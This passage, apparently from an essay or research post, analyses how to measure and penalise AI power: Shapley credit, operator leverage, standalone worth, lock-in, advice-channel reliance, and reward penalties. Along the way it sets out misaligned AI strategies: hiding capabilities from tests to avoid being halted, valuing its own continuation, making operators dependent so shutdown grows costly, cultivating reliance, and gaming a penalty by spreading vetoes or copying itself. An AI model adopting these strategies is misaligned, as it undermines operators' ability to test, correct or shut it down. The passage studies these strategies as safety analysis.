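| 99 | 0.004 | 10.003 |

A single system loses its leverage as soon as the operators can hire a second one on the same terms. As the number of systems grows, the credit of each falls towards w but not below it. So when there are very many systems, credit would be quite a good estimate of a system's standalone worth on the operators' scale.

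Competition between AI developers would thus protect the operators from a supplier that threatened to stop work, but it wouldn't protect anyone from what a system could do after leaving. It might make that problem worse, because 99 systems that could each earn 10 alone could earn 990 between them if they didn't interfere with each other.

The formula assumes that an AI can't do two jobs at once. If it could leave a copy running its own business while it worked for the operators, it would give up nothing, and a single system with w = 10 would get 30 instead of 25.

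### Four AIs

Credit can stray a long way from the things we might want to know about an AI, as four examples show.

| The AI | Standalone worth | Leverage | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient and indispensable | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| One of nine, each able to earn 10 alone | 10 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Has hidden resources | 30, recorded as 0 | 40 | 35, recorded as 20 |
| Hard to replace after adoption | 0 | 16, rising to 40 | 12, rising to 20 |

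The obedient AI does whatever its operators ask and can do nothing without them. Its credit is high because it is useful and has no substitute. If it is unable to refuse, it has no power over the operators, although a thief with the administrator's password could use it to threaten them. If it could refuse but never does, it is less clear whether it has power over them. Bales notes that on some views, the ability to illegitimately control others counts as domination even if nobody ever uses it. On those views, the operators would have reason to worry even before the AI first refused.

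The AI that is one of nine has only about half as much credit, and its operators could replace it the same day. But it can still earn 10 after they dismiss it, perhaps because it has a bank account and rents its own machines. Ranking by credit therefore places it below the other AI, even though it is the one that can act alone.

What an AI can do alone depends partly on how many outsiders are willing to supply it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves that, in its model of bargaining between people and AIs, interchangeable human suppliers have no bargaining power over an AI that needs what they sell. Each gets only what it would have had with no deal, because the AI can always go to another. An AI that can rent machines from any of ten cloud companies depends on the cloud industry, but no one company can stop it by refusing unless the other nine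 refuse too.

The third AI has resources that the operators don't know about. They record its standalone worth as 0 and calculate a credit of 20, when the correct figures are 30 and 35. No formula for dividing the outcome can fix this, because the error is in the table of values that the formula uses.

An AI might have good reason to cause such an error. In one of Mohseni's results, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one. If continuing is worth V to the AI and a test has a probability η of exposing an AI that hides its ability, hiding is worthwhile whenever its drawbacks amount to less than (1 − η)V. For example, if continuing is worth 50 and the test catches 40% of attempts, hiding is worthwhile when its drawbacks amount to less than 30. If they amounted to only 5, the test would have to catch at least 90% of attempts to remove the incentive. The result assumes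 that highly capable AIs are not too common. It also applies to AIs with good intentions, as long as they value continuing, so hiding its ability would not prove that an AI was hostile.

B was a good alternative to the fourth AI when the operators adopted it, but switching would now cost too much for B to be a practical replacement. The fourth AI's credit and leverage have both risen, although it still can do nothing alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation from the operators' side. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because the organisation has no workable alternative.

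Suppose the operators suspect this AI will do 200 worth of damage, which they could prevent by shutting it down. Shutting it down makes sense when the probability of damage times 200 is greater than what they would lose. With leverage of 16 they need to be 8% sure, and with leverage of 40 they need to be 20% sure. If they had also let their engineers go and could produce only 30 unaided, they would need to be 35% sure.

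The AI's retained power is the same throughout, because retained power concerns what happens after the operators refuse. But the rise in leverage makes them less likely to refuse, so a test that found no retained power would not be enough to show that the operators were in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who still have the necessary skills, and practised procedures for switching over. These would reduce how certain the operators need to be before acting.

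### Credit now, power later

Someone who wants to penalise credit could accept all of this and reply that credit matters as an early sign of later power. An AI that has done well gains its operators' trust, perhaps some resources, and a role in their work that they would find hard to fill without it.

After a very profitable year, the operators might trust the AI enough to give it its own machines and a payment account, and its standalone worth might rise from 0 to 15. This is a realistic worry, and Bales includes people voluntarily handing over power among the claims on which fears of an AI takeover depend. But the AI would gain this power only when the operators gave it those resources. An equally successful AI without them would still have a standalone worth of 0.

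An AI also gains no resources from its credit unless somebody pays it. If people paid AIs, or firms that AIs ran, relative shares of credit could matter a great deal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states without any coordinated attempt by AIs to take it. Economies have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people's work. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70%. If AIs did most of the work, people would have less to spend and would gain little by going on strike.

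Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even while people became richer. If people's income doubled from 60 to 120 while the income of AI-run firms grew from 20 to 1,000, people could buy more of most things, but the firms could outbid them for land and energy and spend far more on lobbying. This is probably the best case for treating a share of the outcome as a form of power. It works because the parties use their shares to compete for things in limited supply.

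People can also lose power before an AI has earned any credit. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human skills, an effect Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The operators' fallback might drop from 60 to 50 before the AI arrives.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams win work because they are efficient, but their work expresses different values from the work of people alone, the teams' values will spread. The AI's success then helps its influence grow. But the person in each team might hold most of the credit, so penalising the AI's share wouldn't necessarily slow that spread.

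Deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, as *Who's in Charge?* points out, but reliance can build up. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who takes advice from an AI that can do nothing except talk. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

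where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose that the person follows the advice 10% of the time at first, with η at 0.2 and δ at 0.05. The figure reaches about 50% after three messages and eventually levels off at 80%.

Oberman measures people's power by what they could guarantee themselves whatever the AI said. Relying more on the AI never increases this guarantee, as long as the AI can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. Whether an AI that seeks approval will build up reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the AI's best policy never builds up reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen.

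This supports the reply in one way, since helpful advice earns trust, which gives the AI influence. But in the same model, an AI can also build reliance by recommending what the person was already going to do. Such recommendations don't change the outcome, so the AI gets no credit for them, but its influence over later decisions still grows. A penalty on credit would not prevent this. Oberman finds that an externally imposed limit on influence restricts how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and that clearing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. The results are mathematical, with no human subjects, and don't cover people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

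Mohseni's bargaining model gives a more direct reason to separate credit from power. People and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help. Unless people can threaten it, the AI will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because their help is worth no more than that. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain their work. They can get it from an AI with a θ of 0.7, where the limit is 30%, but not from one with a θ of 0.85, where the limit is 15%.

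This condition doesn't depend on how productive the AI is. A more productive AI gains more from cooperation, but it could also produce more alone, and the two effects cancel out. An AI could therefore become ten times as useful without weakening people's position, but learning to maintain its own power supply could weaken it badly. Mohseni assumes that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, which seems plausible but doesn't follow from the model.

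People who expect to lose their bargaining position may also act early to prevent it. Suppose they get 80 of today's 100, and a more independent AI would produce 150 but leave them only 70. They would do better to stop the AI from becoming more independent, even though both sides would prefer a split of 85 for the people and 65 for the AI to stopping it. To secure that split, the AI would have to make a promise that still bound it after it no longer needed them, and its present credit of 20 has no bearing on whether it could.

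The relative importance of leverage and standalone worth may also change over time, but credit always gives them equal weight. Bales observes that an AI has reason to seek power over people only while it can use their labour or has something to fear from them. A far more capable AI might have neither reason, and its ability to act alone would then matter much more than its ability to withhold work.

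Credit often comes before power, but either can exist without the other. Operators who worry about the transition would do better to track the access they have granted, the money they have paid out and the skills they have lost, because they can observe these directly.

### What to penalise

Suppose an AI's reward is the output of its work with the operators, minus λ times whatever the designer wants to discourage. The AI can choose among four plans. One is to rent servers from outsiders, which would speed up its work and let it earn 15 if the operators refused to cooperate. The last four columns show its reward when λ is 1, using standalone worth in place of the broader measure of retained power.

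| Plan | Output | Operators' fallback | The AI alone | No penalty | Penalty on credit | Penalty on leverage | Penalty on retained power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as now | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Work and train the staff | 95 | 80 | 0 | 95 | 87.5 | 80 | 95 |
| Work on outside servers | 110 | 60 | 15 | 110 | 77.5 | 60 | 95 |
| Do nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

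With no penalty, the AI rents the servers. With a penalty on retained power it works as it does now, and with a penalty on credit or on leverage it trains the staff. The penalty on credit does quite well here, and rearranging the reward shows why:

$$\text{output}-\lambda\,\text{credit}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Bigr)\text{output}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(\text{fallback}-\text{standalone worth}\bigr)$$

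The AI has a reason to help the operators manage without it and to avoid acquiring abilities of its own. But it has less reason to do useful work. When λ is above 2, more output lowers its reward. If λ is 3, it would do best to train the staff and then stop working, or to do nothing if the staff couldn't learn.

The AI could also reduce its credit in ways that help nobody. If it arranged for eight companies to each hold a veto over the project, its credit would fall from 20 to 4, but the operators would still lose 40 without it. Whether the vetoes made the AI safer would depend on whether the companies ever used them.

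A penalty on leverage encourages an AI to document its work, keep records in formats that rival systems can read, and teach people to do what it does. This would have helped the operators who found that they could no longer switch to B. It also discourages useful work more strongly than a penalty on credit does, because a gain of 40 brings a penalty of 40λ instead of 20λ. An AI could also make itself replaceable in a dangerous way, by giving copies of itself to a hundred independent companies. It would then have no leverage, but each copy would keep whatever it could do alone.

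A penalty on retained power doesn't limit how useful the AI can be, and it gives the AI a reason to stay dependent on its operators, but it doesn't stop the operators from becoming dependent on the AI. If outsiders apply the penalty after testing the AI, it also gives the AI a reason to hide what it can do, as in Mohseni's model.

Leverage is probably the easiest of the three to measure, because the operators can switch the AI off for a day and see how they manage, although a day may be too short to reveal a slow decline. Credit requires estimates of both leverage and standalone worth. Retained power is the hardest to measure, because it covers many possible goals and depends on a refusal that perhaps nobody would want to stage. A designer who can estimate credit already has separate estimates of leverage and standalone worth and can penalise each as heavily as seems right, whereas penalising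 credit would penalise both equally.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an AI with a penalty on its Shapley value or its leverage. The closest test of a penalty on retained power is Turner and colleagues' work on AUP in small grid worlds. Their penalty covers changes in the agent's ability to pursue various goals, but it doesn't measure what the agent could do if its operators refused to cooperate.

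But researchers have trained many systems to seek credit. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards score each agent by how much worse the group would have done without its action. Li and colleagues train pairs of language models, a Thinker and a Solver, and reward the Thinker in the same way, so it gains nothing when the Solver learns to manage alone. This is harmless when two models are solving mathematics problems, but an AI rewarded this way for helping human operators would have a reason to keep them from learning to do without it.
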